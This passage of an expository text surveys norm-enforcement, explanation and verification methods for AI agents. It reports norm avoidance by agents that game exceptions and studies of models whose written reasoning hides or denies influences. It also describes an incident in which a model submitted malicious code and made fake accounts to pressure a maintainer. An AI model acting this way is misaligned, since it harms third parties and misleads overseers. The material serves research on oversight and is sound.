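Not all other designs that use explicit norms or reasons act while the agent runs. A restraining bolt changes the agent's reward during training and doesn't block any actions. The builder writes norms as formulas about sequences of events, and the reward depends on whether the agent's behaviour satisfies them. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) presents a version in which the agent minimises penalties for violations instead of maximising rewards for compliance. Its case studies cover exceptions, obligations tied to particular times, and contrary-to-duty obligations. A norm such as "if the robot is in the playground, it must be out within two steps" would suit this method.

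π-NoCCHIO, which Alcaraz presented in March 2026, also acts during training. As in the Jiminy architecture, each stakeholder has a representative, which here argues about when a norm applies. After each action, a component called the judge works out which arguments hold in the new state. Suppose a taxi has stopped on the road, where stopping is forbidden. The taxi company argues that taxis may stop for passengers. The police argue that this exception lapses when there is a parking space nearby, as there is here. The police's argument defeats the company's, so the prohibition stands and the agent receives a violation signal of −1. The agent learns from this signal with a lexicographic ordering that puts avoiding violations first.

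The company can remove the representatives after training, which keeps its business arrangements private and saves computing power. It can reconnect them after an accident to work out which norms applied. But while they are removed, nothing checks the agent's actions as it drives, so the norms influence it only through what it has learnt. In the simplest test, a simulated taxi on a grid of 100 squares had to collect a passenger under three norms. After two million training steps, it committed no violations and earned 77 of the 79 points possible without one.

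In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) put three modules around an agent of almost any design, including a language model. A moral module uses reasons, and an order of priority among them, to determine which kinds of action are permissible. A decision-making module contains the original agent and chooses a specific action. A guard then checks whether that action is of a permissible kind and, if it isn't, can block it and request another. A moral advisor, who may be a person or a committee, corrects the system case by case, stating which action was wrong, what the agent should have done, and why.

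In an example of GRACE, a patient tells an AI therapist that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The moral module contains only a reason to protect private data, such as the patient's location, so the therapist does nothing. The advisor replies that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the module adds this reason and ranks it above privacy. Next time the patient adds, "please do not intervene in my plan". Reporting the risk now conflicts with respecting the patient's wish, and the module has no priority between the two. GRACE permits both reporting and not intervening, and leaves the choice to the decision-making module, which may base it on the risk to the patient but also on its own objective.

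That is an odd place to leave the hardest decision, since the design is meant to keep moral reasoning separate from the pursuit of goals. A builder could require the system to ask the advisor whenever a conflict has no priority, but in an emergency the answer might come too late. Two small implementations exist, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models, and Jahn and colleagues plan a systematic evaluation.

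| Method | What it needs | What it returns | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield | A formal rule and a model of what may follow | The allowed actions | While the agent runs |
| Normative supervisor | Norms in defeasible deontic logic and labels for the current state | The allowed actions, or the least bad one | While the agent runs |
| Restraining bolt | Norms as formulas about sequences of events | Penalties | During training |
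| π-NoCCHIO | Norms, facts about the state and each stakeholder's arguments | A violation signal | During training |
| GRACE | Reasons, priorities and an advisor | Permissible kinds of action with reasons, then approval or a block | While the agent runs |

Blocking is better suited to prohibitions than to duties to act. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, an earlier thesis on the approach behind GRACE, describes a delivery robot crossing a narrow bridge where people may be standing or may have fallen into the river. The thesis suggests a shield to stop the robot pushing anyone off the bridge, but trained behaviour for rescuing a drowning person. A shield could block every action except swimming towards the person, but this helps only if the robot has learnt to swim.

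### Norm avoidance

An agent can pass every check a supervisor makes and still defeat the purpose of the norm. For example, Pac-Man might be forbidden to eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating a ghost still earns points, so Pac-Man can score more by deliberately moving next to orange ghosts and eating them under the exception. The supervisor would allow this because it does not violate the norms as written.

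This is norm avoidance, which Alcaraz compares to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside. It also occurred in training, in a second version of the taxi test. Waiting carried no penalty until the taxi had a passenger, and a late taxi was allowed to speed in the evening. The agent waited for evening before collecting its passenger, then drove fast, and earned the maximum of 140.5 points with no violations. A courier that can choose how it loads its parcels could do the same by carrying one box of emergency medicine on every trip.

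Alcaraz defines a step as norm avoidant if an exception has defeated a norm, the step does not comply with that norm, and the agent fails to meet certain conditions. There are two:

- Something outside the agent caused the exception, and no route that complies with the norm leads to the agent's goal.
- The exception arose on a fully compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant route would have avoided it.

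Under the definition as written, an agent is at fault if it fails at least one condition. A car that drives on the pavement because a fallen tree blocks the only road would then be at fault, since it meets only the first condition. But the car is blameless in Alcaraz's examples, so the definition makes sense only if meeting either condition excuses the agent.

To find out who caused an exception, the agent learns another action value, Q_D(s, a, n). This is 0 if it expects no exception to norm n after taking action a, and falls towards −1 as an exception becomes more likely. The agent is responsible for the exception if some other available action x was better in this respect:

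Q_D(s, x, n) > Q_D(s, a, n)

Suppose moving left gives a value of −0.9, because it will probably bring Pac-Man next to an orange ghost, and moving right gives −0.3. Pac-Man is responsible for what follows if it moves left, but not if ghosts have cornered it and every move gives −1. The agent records whether it was responsible, so it can't cause an exception and later treat it as caused by someone else.

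The test is so strict that an agent counts as responsible if it picks an action worth −0.301 when another is worth −0.300, although the difference may come from an error in its estimates. A real agent would need some tolerance for such small differences.

Alcaraz then proposes three lexicographic orderings.

- **Lex** minimises violations, then non-compliance under exceptions the agent caused, and then maximises reward.
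- **Lex-C** puts two further aims before reward: reaching as many goals as possible, and then complying with norms even where an exception applies.
- **Lex-O** is like Lex-C but forgives an exception the agent caused if, at some earlier point, it was on a route to a goal that involved no violation and no expected misuse of the exception.

Alcaraz tried them on six small cases, along with an agent that maximises reward alone.

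| Case | Conduct that Alcaraz considers right | Which agents do it |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks the only road, and cars may then use the pavement | Drive on the pavement | All four |
| The same, but there is a longer way round | Take the longer way | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| A household may buy from the national grid only if it has used less than its best share of a common energy pool | Use the full share and don't buy | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
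| The same, but using less lets the household share energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
| A tram may speed only if it is late, and waiting would bring more passengers | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| The same, but the stop is busy and serving it is a goal in itself | Wait, then keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

The reward-only agent gets one of the six cases right, Lex four, Lex-C five and Lex-O all six. The orderings therefore work as intended, but this is weak evidence that they would work elsewhere, because the cases are tiny and deterministic, and Alcaraz built them from the same distinctions as the definition. The fourth case is also debatable, as Alcaraz admits, and anyone who thinks the household should not buy can use Lex-C. Lex-C and Lex-O require the designer to specify which states count as goals, while Lex does not.

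Sometimes it is easier to repair the exception. A builder could let Pac-Man eat an orange ghost only if the ghost approached Pac-Man, which requires a label for who moved towards whom. The courier's exception could apply only to trips to the address on the medicine. Neither repair deals with the possibility that agents might create exceptions for one another, which Alcaraz leaves for later work. For example, one courier could load the medicine and another could use it as an excuse.

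### A robot arm under legal rules

In Pac-Man the labels are always correct because the supervisor reads them from the game, but a robot has to infer them from a camera. Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, measured how much this difference matters. Their simulated robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a grid of nine cells, each about 13 cm wide, from one cell to the opposite cell. The centre cell is off limits. A yellow sign means the arm must first take the cube to a yellow check-in cell. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may enter the centre. Otherwise, the sign turns red and the arm must stop.

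The arm isn't a reinforcement learning agent. It plans with a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera will see after each push. Other small networks estimate the cube's position from that prediction, and a program for defeasible deontic logic determines which positions the law forbids. The researchers compared three versions of the arm over 400 runs each. One ignored the law, one discarded any plan with a predicted violation, and one subtracted a fixed penalty for each predicted violation.

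The arm that discarded illegal plans kept every part of the cube out of forbidden cells in 64.7% of runs, 5.9 times the rate of the arm without law. The arm with the penalty almost always delivered the cube, but it followed the rule about the centre in only 44.8% of runs. These results support blocking illegal plans over penalising them, although a larger penalty might have narrowed the gap.

Most of the remaining violations came from errors in perception. The predicted position of the cube was wrong by 3.1 cm on average, and by more than a whole cell in the worst 1% of pushes. The same planner complied in 93% of runs when given the cube's true position. Adding a 4 cm safety margin around the cube raised compliance from 64.7% to 88.7% without improving perception.

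The margin also raised the share of runs in which the cube reached its goal. Without it, the law-abiding arm succeeded in only 66.2% of runs. Violations caused much of this shortfall, because each one turned the sign red and stopped the arm. Errors also triggered obligations that did not apply. A contrary-to-duty rule requiring the arm to leave the centre took effect 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not there.

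The reasoning worked well. When the arm could move the cube into the centre, it did so 7.4% of the time if the sign forbade it and 53.5% of the time if the sign permitted it. A legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, while planning a push took 12.5 seconds. In a further test, the researchers added a rule during the run that sent the cube back to its starting cell and closed the centre again. This left the cube illegally in the centre in 152 of the 400 runs, though in 112 of those it had entered with permission. The arm removed it by the next step in 114 of the 152.

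### One law, several readings

The rule "The cube must not be in the centre cell" can be measured in four ways, all consistent with its wording. It can refer to the middle of the cube or to any part of it, and it can apply along the whole path or only where the cube comes to rest. Waldner and colleagues scored the same 400 runs of the law-abiding arm under each reading, for this rule alone.

| | Whole path | Resting positions only |
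|---|---|---|
| Middle of the cube | 94.8% | 97.8% |
| Any part of the cube | 65.5% | 83.3% |

The arm behaves identically in all four cells of the table, yet its compliance ranges from 65.5% to 97.8%. Both figures are correct, so a supplier could advertise the higher one while a critic quotes the lower. This comparison can't show whether the arm would have behaved differently if it had planned under another reading.

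Whoever drafts the rule may never notice the ambiguity, because it appears only when an engineer builds the check. Waldner and colleagues recommend publishing each rule along with how its drafters meant it to be measured. For the courier, the residents should decide whether a wheel over the edge of the grass counts as entering the playground. They should also decide how much margin the robot must leave for errors in its position, since a map that is wrong by a metre can turn a legal route into a violation.

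### The agent behind the shield

The main objection to all run-time blocking is that it doesn't change the agent's aims. The shielded courier still values the playground at 10 and the road at 8. It takes the road only because the shield has removed the alternatives, and it will return to the playground as soon as the shield fails. Until then, its training favours exploiting any gap in the rules, such as an alley the shield doesn't cover or an exception the courier can bring about. Neufeld and colleagues concede part of this when they describe the supervisor as a way to make "artificial amoral agents" act as a moral agent might in certain contexts.

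They reply that people can read the supervisor's rules and change them without retraining the agent. The residents can see the rule that forbids the playground, and a new exception takes effect at the next step. With the vegetarian Pac-Man, for example, the log helped the researchers find the missing norms.

This reply is strong where the labels are reliable and the actions few. It is weaker for a language-model agent, whose possible actions include any message or command it can write. GRACE's guard, for instance, has to judge whether dialling a particular number counts as reporting a risk of harm. The more such judgements a shield has to make, the more chances an agent has to exploit a wrong one if its training rewards doing so, and the more the agent's aims matter.

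π-NoCCHIO lets an operator switch a norm on or off for a trained agent, but Alcaraz warns that an attacker could do the same. The suggested protection is to prevent the operator from switching the most sensitive norms. The playground norm should be one of them.

A builder can both train the agent to respect the norm and shield it, so the objection and the reply are compatible. Suppose the courier's shield fails on one delivery in 100. A courier trained on delivery alone would then drive through the playground about once in 100 deliveries, while one trained with a penalty of 6 would still take the road. To find out which kind of courier they have, the builder can count how often the shield removes the agent's top-ranked action and run the agent in a simulator with the shield off.

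## Explaining what the agent does and whether it was justified

Two couriers that always take the road may do so for different reasons. One learned with a penalty of 6 and now values the road most. The other still values the playground most, but a shield stops it from going there. Residents couldn't tell the two apart by watching them, so the builder needs other ways to find out what an agent is pursuing and why it chose a particular action. Even complete answers to those questions may not settle whether the action was acceptable.

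### What is the agent pursuing?

The easiest method is to watch examples. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) uses the principle that, if the robot acts optimally, a demonstration rules out every reward under which a different route would have been better. Suppose an observer knows the courier's returns and the chance of a blocked alley, but not the penalty weight w. Seeing the courier take the road shows only that w is at least 5, the threshold calculated earlier.

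Another thousand trips by road would not show whether the courier has a weight of 5.1, a weight of 500 or a bound that no reward can outweigh, because all three are consistent with those trips. To tell them apart, the builder has to change the situation, for instance by raising the playground's return to 30 in a simulator. A courier trained there with a weight of 6 would choose the playground, while a bounded one would stay on the road.

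Examples also mislead because of how they are selected. If a courier uses the alley, five randomly chosen clips have a 33% chance of showing no violation. An inspector looking for bias should choose matched clips, such as a lending agent's decisions on two applicants who differ only in their group.

Narayan tested whether extra exercises help people learn from demonstrations. The 39 participants, in groups of 12 to 14, studied two simulated robots and then predicted their routes. One group only made predictions, another also explained them, and a third began by correcting a wrong route. The results supported none of the six hypotheses. Among the 30 people who returned a day or so later, the groups with extra exercises had improved and the prediction-only group had got worse, but the differences were not statistically significant. Narayan takes this as a sign of better retention, but it is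 weak evidence with groups of 8 to 12. The task mattered more than the exercises, as participants in the immediate test did much better with a delivery taxi than with a robot whose rewards were more finely balanced.

A policy summary condenses many episodes into a short description. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) presents a program that produces these summaries for teams of robots. The program lists the tasks each robot completed and merges the lists into a diagram, with arrows showing which tasks came before others. It can then answer questions such as "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" To do so, it finds the shortest logical formula that separates the moments when they did C from the others, and turns it into a sentence such as "Task A must be complete, and task B may need to be." In user studies, people who had these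 summaries and answers understood the robots better.

The same kind of query could reveal bias. If the formula for when a lender refuses applicants contains a postcode, the builder has a reason to investigate. But a formula can only use features that somebody listed, and the features that occur alongside refusals may not cause them.

Summaries can also hide rare events. When episodes differ, Boggess and colleagues suggest showing a representative diagram, such as the most frequent one. For a courier that uses the alley, the most frequent episode goes from the alley straight to the customer, so the diagram omits the 20 deliveries in 100 that cross the playground. The builder should ask for a separate summary of the episodes with violations.

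A third approach displays the rewards the agent expects at each coming step instead of adding them into one value. With a penalty of 6, a courier entering the alley would expect about −1.2 at the playground and 9 at the customer's door. This shows that the agent's estimates include a possible violation. But −1.2 is an average over trips that each incur either 0 or −6. If a lending agent predicted different repayments from two applicants with identical finances, that would suggest its estimates depend on the applicants' group.

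### Whether people can identify the goal

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, measured how well people interpret such explanations. (XRL is explainable reinforcement learning.) They trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, rewarding each for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and the ghosts they make edible, surviving, or losing a life quickly.

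A hundred people saw moments from the game, each with an explanation, and chose which of the four goals the agent had. They answered four questions for each kind of explanation. One kind was a video from the agent's training that began in a similar situation, and another gave the expected rewards over the next 40 steps. The other two covered only the next action. One stated it in words, and the other was a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the screen that most influenced the choice.

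| Explanation | Correct answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Ease, out of 5 | Understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 53.0% | 44 | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Predicted future rewards | 34.9% | 9 | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 8 | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 5 | 2.72 | 3.23 |

Guessing would give 25% correct answers, and about five in 100 people who guessed would get at least three of four right. Only the video produced clearly better results than guessing for every goal. The predicted rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, which people identified 50.5% of the time. It was the only agent with negative rewards, so people could recognize it by the minus sign. For the other three goals, accuracy with predicted rewards averaged about 30%. Accuracy with the video also varied by goal. It was 69.3% for the agent that hunted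 ghosts and 40.5% for the one that ate dots.

Participants' ratings of the explanations poorly reflected how much each one helped. They rated a written description of the next action almost as easy to understand as the video, although the description barely helped them. They rated the predicted rewards lowest, but their answers with this explanation were the second most accurate. Participants said they were very confident in 48 answers about the next action, but only about 21% of these were right.

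The study used only one game and asked each person only four questions for each explanation. It had no attention checks after the introduction, and some participants said the task confused them. Its ranking of the methods may therefore not hold elsewhere. Its warning about ratings is better supported, because Towers and colleagues cite two earlier studies, with different tasks, that also found high confidence alongside poor performance.

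### Why this action?

A program can make a saliency map by blurring or removing one part of the input at a time and recording how much the agent's preference for its chosen action changes. If a lender's decision depends heavily on the postcode field, the map will highlight that field, so saliency maps are a quick way to check for suspicious inputs. But they don't show how the agent uses an input, so a highlighted ghost might be something Ms. Pacman is hunting or fleeing. In Towers and colleagues' study, people tried to identify an agent's goal after seeing the map, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. They probably assumed that the features important to the network were the ones a person with that goal would look at.

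A contrastive explanation answers "Why this rather than that?", which is what people usually mean by "why". Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, generate such explanations for a program that schedules nurses using written rules. To explain an action, their method forbids it, plans again and lists the rules the new plan breaks. For example, to explain why a nurse called Zelda had a particular Saturday off, it tries schedules without that day off and finds that they break the rule about Zelda's preferred days. The program isn't a learning agent, but the method is easy to adapt to one.

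Another example shows how such an explanation can be too strong. A user asks why a nurse called Howard did not have a certain day shift. The program gives Howard that shift and searches for alternative schedules, but it stops after five seconds, before finishing the search, without a new schedule. The best schedule so far gives a colleague an unwanted night shift. Yet the explanation is that "all possible schedules" would violate the rules. It includes a note that other schedules may break different rules, but not that one might break none. Of 12 people surveyed, nine said that the explanation made sense at once and three after rereading it, although five wanted more information. They were not asked whether it was correct.

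The impression an explanation gives also depends on which alternative the agent's action is compared with. Suppose a courier with a penalty weight of 4 takes the alley. Compared with the playground, it gives up 1 unit of return to avoid 0.8 expected violations, which sounds considerate. Compared with the road, it gains 1 unit of return and adds 0.2 expected violations. Both comparisons are true, but the second matters more to the residents because the road was available and harmless.

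These figures are available only if the agent keeps its rewards separate. It learns one action value for each source of reward and adds them to choose an action.

| Route | Value from delivery | Value from violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | 10 | −4 | 6 |
| Alley | 9 | −0.8 | 8.2 |
| Road | 8 | 0 | 8 |

When the program splits the value into parts, it must update each part using the step the whole agent will take next. Suppose the courier could also wait at the alley's dead end and never deliver. If the program instead used the best next step for each part alone, the delivery value would be based on driving on and the violation value on waiting. The alley would then appear to bring the full 9 with no violations.

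Alcaraz gives an example of an agent that keeps the values for reward and violations separate and puts avoiding violations first. A taxi needs to collect a nearby customer. Stopping on the road has an expected reward of 100 and driving at 70 km/h has 80, but each leads to one violation. Driving at 50 km/h has an expected reward of 60 and driving at 30 km/h has 40, both without violations, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h. The answer to "Why not stop here?" is then clear: stopping would earn 40 more units of reward but break a norm.

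Splitting rewards can expose a biased estimate too. A lender's values might show that it refuses group B because it expects many defaults, and the builder could then find that this expectation is based on two loans. The method does not reveal harms that the designers left out of the reward, such as noise that nobody penalised. It also repeats the detector's errors, so a detector that misses half of all violations would make the alley look half as risky as it is.

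A distilled decision tree is meant to explain the whole policy at once. The builder runs the network in many situations, records its choices, and trains a small tree of yes-or-no questions to predict them. A reader can follow the questions from top to bottom and would notice one about postcode. However, when two features are closely related, the tree may use one where the network uses the other, so the absence of a postcode question does not prove that the lender's network ignores postcode.

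The usual measure of such a tree is how often its output matches the network's, which can be very misleading when violations are rare. Suppose a courier cuts through the playground when its parcel is overdue, which happens on one delivery in 100, and otherwise takes the road. A tree that always predicts "road" matches the network 99% of the time but misses every violation. The builder should collect extra examples of rare situations and report agreement on them separately. If the tree is accurate enough to replace the network, it becomes both the policy and the explanation, and it is easier to verify than the network.

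### Was it acceptable?

Saying that an agent maximised its reward doesn't show that it acted acceptably, because the same is true of every agent that has learned its task perfectly. It is true of the courier that drives through the playground for a return of 10 and of the one that avoids the playground because of a penalty. If the reward already contains the right moral considerations, those considerations provide the justification, and the builder should state them.

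Knoks and Slavkovik make an action easier to justify by separating the reasons for it from the moral theory that explains why they are reasons. If someone asks why you ought to save a drowning child instead of keeping a dinner appointment, it is enough to say that the child would otherwise die. A utilitarian and a Kantian would explain differently why that fact counts as a reason, but both could accept that it does. So the courier's builder can justify a trip to the residents without first settling which theory of ethics is correct.

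A normative supervisor provides the materials, because it works out which actions are allowed from explicit norms. For a delivery of emergency medicine, its record might contain the following:

- **Facts:** the robot is at the playground gate, and the parcel holds emergency medicine.
- **Norms that apply:** the robot must stay out of the playground, but it may enter with emergency medicine.
- **Priority:** the exception outranks the prohibition.
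- **Conclusion:** the robot may enter.

A program can turn this into a sentence that a resident can dispute, for example by saying that the parcel held shampoo or that the exception should cover only urgent cases. Counting the records by district would show whether most of the exceptions affect the families around one playground.

The record of a single step can make bad conduct look acceptable. At the alley's dead end, the supervisor may find no compliant action and choose the least bad one. That may excuse the last step but not the decision to enter the alley, so the builder has to keep records for the whole route. A courier that carries one box of medicine on every trip to qualify for an exception would also have a perfect record each time, unless the record includes how the exception arose. The record also doesn't show why the agent preferred one allowed action to another, so explaining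 that still requires the methods above.

When several parties have a say, a graph of arguments can do the same job. In the earlier taxi example from π-NoCCHIO, the taxi's exception attacks the norm against stopping on the road, and the argument about nearby parking attacks the exception. To reach a verdict, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It keeps only the arguments that the facts support. Here the nearest car park is within 40 metres and has at least ten free spaces, so the parking argument is present.

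2. It accepts every argument that nothing attacks. This includes the parking argument.

3. It rejects whatever the accepted arguments attack, here the taxi's exception.

4. It repeats these steps until nothing changes. The norm no longer has a surviving attacker, so it stands, and the stationary taxi has violated it.

If there were only nine free spaces, the parking argument would no longer apply, the taxi's exception would defeat the norm, and there would be no violation. An investigator can therefore find exactly which fact the verdict depends on and ask whether ten was a sensible threshold.

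If two arguments attack each other, a ranking of the parties decides between them. If that leaves the norm's status undecided, the program reports no violation, which favours the agent. The arguments are also only about the resulting state, not the risk the agent took. A courier that enters the alley would be cleared on the 80 days in 100 when the alley is open and found in violation on the other 20, although it made the same choice each time.

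Alcaraz expects a graph rebuilt after an accident to give investigators hints about the cause. But the trained taxi acts on its learned values, so it may have stopped for a reason that isn't in the graph.

### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

Language-model agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning appears to both explain and justify the action. It is useful as an explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determined the action.

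In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a suggestion that a certain answer is correct. They then check whether the hint changes the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2025 in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes some models that denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably influenced their answers. A builder can test for bias in the same way, by changing only an applicant's group. If the decision changes but the reasoning never mentions the group, the reasoning has omitted a factor that affected the decision.

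Other tests interfere with the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists four.

| What the researcher does | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Asks for the answer without any reasoning | If the answer is the same, the model may not have needed the reasoning |
| Inserts a mistake into the reasoning | If the answer is the same, the model may not have relied on that step |
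| Rewords the reasoning but keeps its meaning | If the answer changes, it depended on the wording |
| Replaces the reasoning with meaningless filler | If the answer is the same, the model did not need the content |

A model's written reasoning may be accurate even if the model did not need it to reach its answer, just as a person can correctly explain a decision made in an instant. So these tests show whether the text affected the answer, which is slightly different from whether the text correctly describes what caused the answer.

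Faithfulness varies with the task and the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 findings that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and 2026 findings that models often keep writing long after their answer is fixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, but it used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. Summaries of the research disagree about the effect of model size. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports particular doubts about larger models, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models are generally more faithful.

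An agent's written reasoning tends to be more reliable on harder tasks, which is a problem for someone judging its conduct. Planning a route through forty streets may require written reasoning, so the text probably reflects the plan. Deciding to ignore a rule may require none, which would make the text least reliable for the decisions the builder most needs to check.

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times using several models, with internet access on and some safety filters off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the worst case, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. No real-world harm resulted.

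In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated and part of the test, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially pronounced in Mythos 5, but models from other providers gave similar results.

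If the targets really had been simulated, the model's reasoning would have partly justified the attack. Such a bad argument is dangerous because an overseer who reads it may mistake the attack for a harmless misunderstanding. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

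The finding shows that an interview is a poor test of a model's conduct. A model that correctly answers whether an attack is harmful can make that judgement, but the judgement may not control what it does. The finding does not prove that the model recognised the harm during the attack, because a direct question may prompt it to consider something it would otherwise have ignored.

### Testing an explanation before relying on it

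An explanation should help people predict what the agent will do. To test this, the builder can show the explanation to inspectors and ask them to predict the agent's choices in new situations, including rare ones where a violation is possible. With four options per question, someone who guesses has about a 4% chance of getting at least nine of 20 right. A second group should make the same predictions without the explanation, since some agents are easy to predict anyway.

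The next step is to change the factor that the explanation identifies as decisive and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as the explanation implies. *Position* (2026) describes this test for written reasoning. If a language-model courier writes that it avoided the playground because children were there, the builder can replay the trip with the playground empty. If the courier still stays away, the reason may be something else, perhaps the norm itself. The builder should also change details that the explanation doesn't mention, such as the customer's name, and check that the behaviour stays the same.

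A courier that learned from numbers may need retraining before a change has any effect, because its policy responds only to what it can observe. With a penalty weight of 4, the split values imply that the alley is the better route if it is blocked on fewer than 25% of days. To test this, the builder can train a copy with the alley blocked on 30% of days, which makes the alley worth 7.8, and see whether that copy takes the road.

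A builder can test whether explanations expose a fault by deliberately training an agent to have one. For example, the builder could train one lending agent to reject applicants from a certain postcode and another without that fault, then ask inspectors to tell them apart using only the explanations. In Towers and colleagues' study, the agent that tried to lose a life served as the faulty agent. People shown a saliency map most often said its goal was to eat dots.

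A justification needs to be checked, because it can be logically valid and still rest on a false label or an outdated norm. Somebody should compare its facts with an independent source, such as the pharmacy's dispatch list for the medicine parcel, and confirm that the norms it cites were in force that day. The residents should also see it, since they may know that the gate by the swings has been locked since spring and that no robot should have been there.

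## Verifying that the agent stays within its limits

An inspector who understands why the courier takes the road still has to verify that it always will. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) sort verification methods partly by whether the guarantee is certain or only probable and whether it covers a single decision or a whole run. They find that no method suits every case. The table adds two procedures relevant to ethical limits, one for obligations and one based on counting test episodes.

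| Procedure | What it needs | What it guarantees | Where it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one decision | The network, a range of inputs and a list of unsafe actions | No input in the range leads to an unsafe action | Large networks, and harm that builds up over several steps |
| Checking whole runs | The policy, a model with probabilities and a rule about sequences | The probability of breaking the rule in the model | Tasks with too many states or no accurate model |
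| Checking obligations | A model with rewards, and a duty | Whether the best policy under the reward fulfils the duty | The same tasks, and trained agents that differ from the best policy |
| Statistical testing | Many independent episodes | An upper limit on the violation rate, with a stated confidence | Very rare violations, and conditions unlike those of the test |

### One decision over a range of inputs

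Sensors are never exact, so it isn't enough to check what a network does for one reading. Suppose the courier must not drive forward when an obstacle is straight ahead. A sensor reports how close the obstacle is as a number x between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning contact. The network gives each action a score, and the robot takes the action with the highest one. In a toy network, driving forward scores 2 + x and turning left scores 4x, so

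forward − left = 2 − 3x

If the builder checks values of x from 0.7 to 1, the difference is always negative, running from −0.1 to −1, so the robot never drives forward in that range. This result covers infinitely many readings, more than any number of test drives could check. Widening the range to start at 0.6 would include a counterexample, an input for which the robot drives into the obstacle, because the difference at x = 0.6 is +0.2.

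One way to check a real network is to search directly for a counterexample, meaning an input that leads to a forbidden outcome. A solver treats the network and the outcome as constraints and either finds an input that satisfies them all or proves none exists. Marzari and colleagues recommend this for debugging, because the builder gets a specific failure to study.

Another approach calculates limits on the scores. For x between 0.7 and 1, the forward score lies between 2.7 and 3 and the left score between 2.8 and 4. Because these ranges overlap, the limits don't rule out that forward could score higher than left, although in fact it can't. The next step is splitting the range of inputs and calculating limits for each part.

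| Closeness x | Highest score for forward | Lowest score for left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 0.775 | 2.775 | 2.8 |
| 0.775 to 0.85 | 2.85 | 3.1 |
| 0.85 to 1 | 3 | 3.4 |

Left now wins in every row, which completes the proof.

Three pieces were enough because there was one input and the scores were straight lines. With 20 distance readings, cutting each range in half once gives more than a million pieces. The network adds further cases. Many networks consist of units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Each unit whose input could be positive or negative within the range doubles the number of cases, so 30 such units give more than a billion. The exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance quickly. In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues report, tools that calculate limits on the scores handled growing numbers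 of checks better than exact solvers did, but loose limits may leave a check undecided.

A builder may also want to know where a policy fails. In the wider range from 0.6 to 1, the robot drives forward for every x below two thirds, which is one sixth of the range. The builder could collect more training data there or have a shield take over. Finding the whole unsafe region exactly is even harder than finding one counterexample. For a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found 90.5% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

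These methods are the most mature in the field, but they cover only one step. The proof above shows that the robot turns left but doesn't establish that the left is clear. The same kind of check would also pass the courier's decision to enter the alley, because entering harms nobody and the trouble comes later.

### Whole runs

Model checking tests every possible run of a model against a written rule. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, explain that it either confirms that every run follows the rule or produces one that breaks it. The rule is usually a formula in temporal logic, where □ means "always", ◇ "eventually" and ○ "at the next step". In their example, a robot must keep returning to two offices, must never enter the conference room while it is busy, and must visit the break room at least once. The courier's norm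 against the playground is □ ¬playground. With the exception for emergency medicine, it becomes □ (playground ⇒ medicine), which allows the robot to be in the playground only while it carries medicine.

When chance affects what the robot does, the builder needs to state the limit as a probability. The formula P≤0.05 [◇ playground] allows the robot to reach the playground on at most 5% of runs. A probabilistic model checker can test whether the policy that always takes the alley meets this limit.

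1. It fixes the policy's action in every state, so that only chance remains.

2. It gives the playground a value of 1, because the robot has arrived there, and gives the customer's door a value of 0 if the robot gets there by the open alley.

3. It works backwards. The dead end leads to the playground, so its value is 1. The alley's value is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the depot's is also 0.2.

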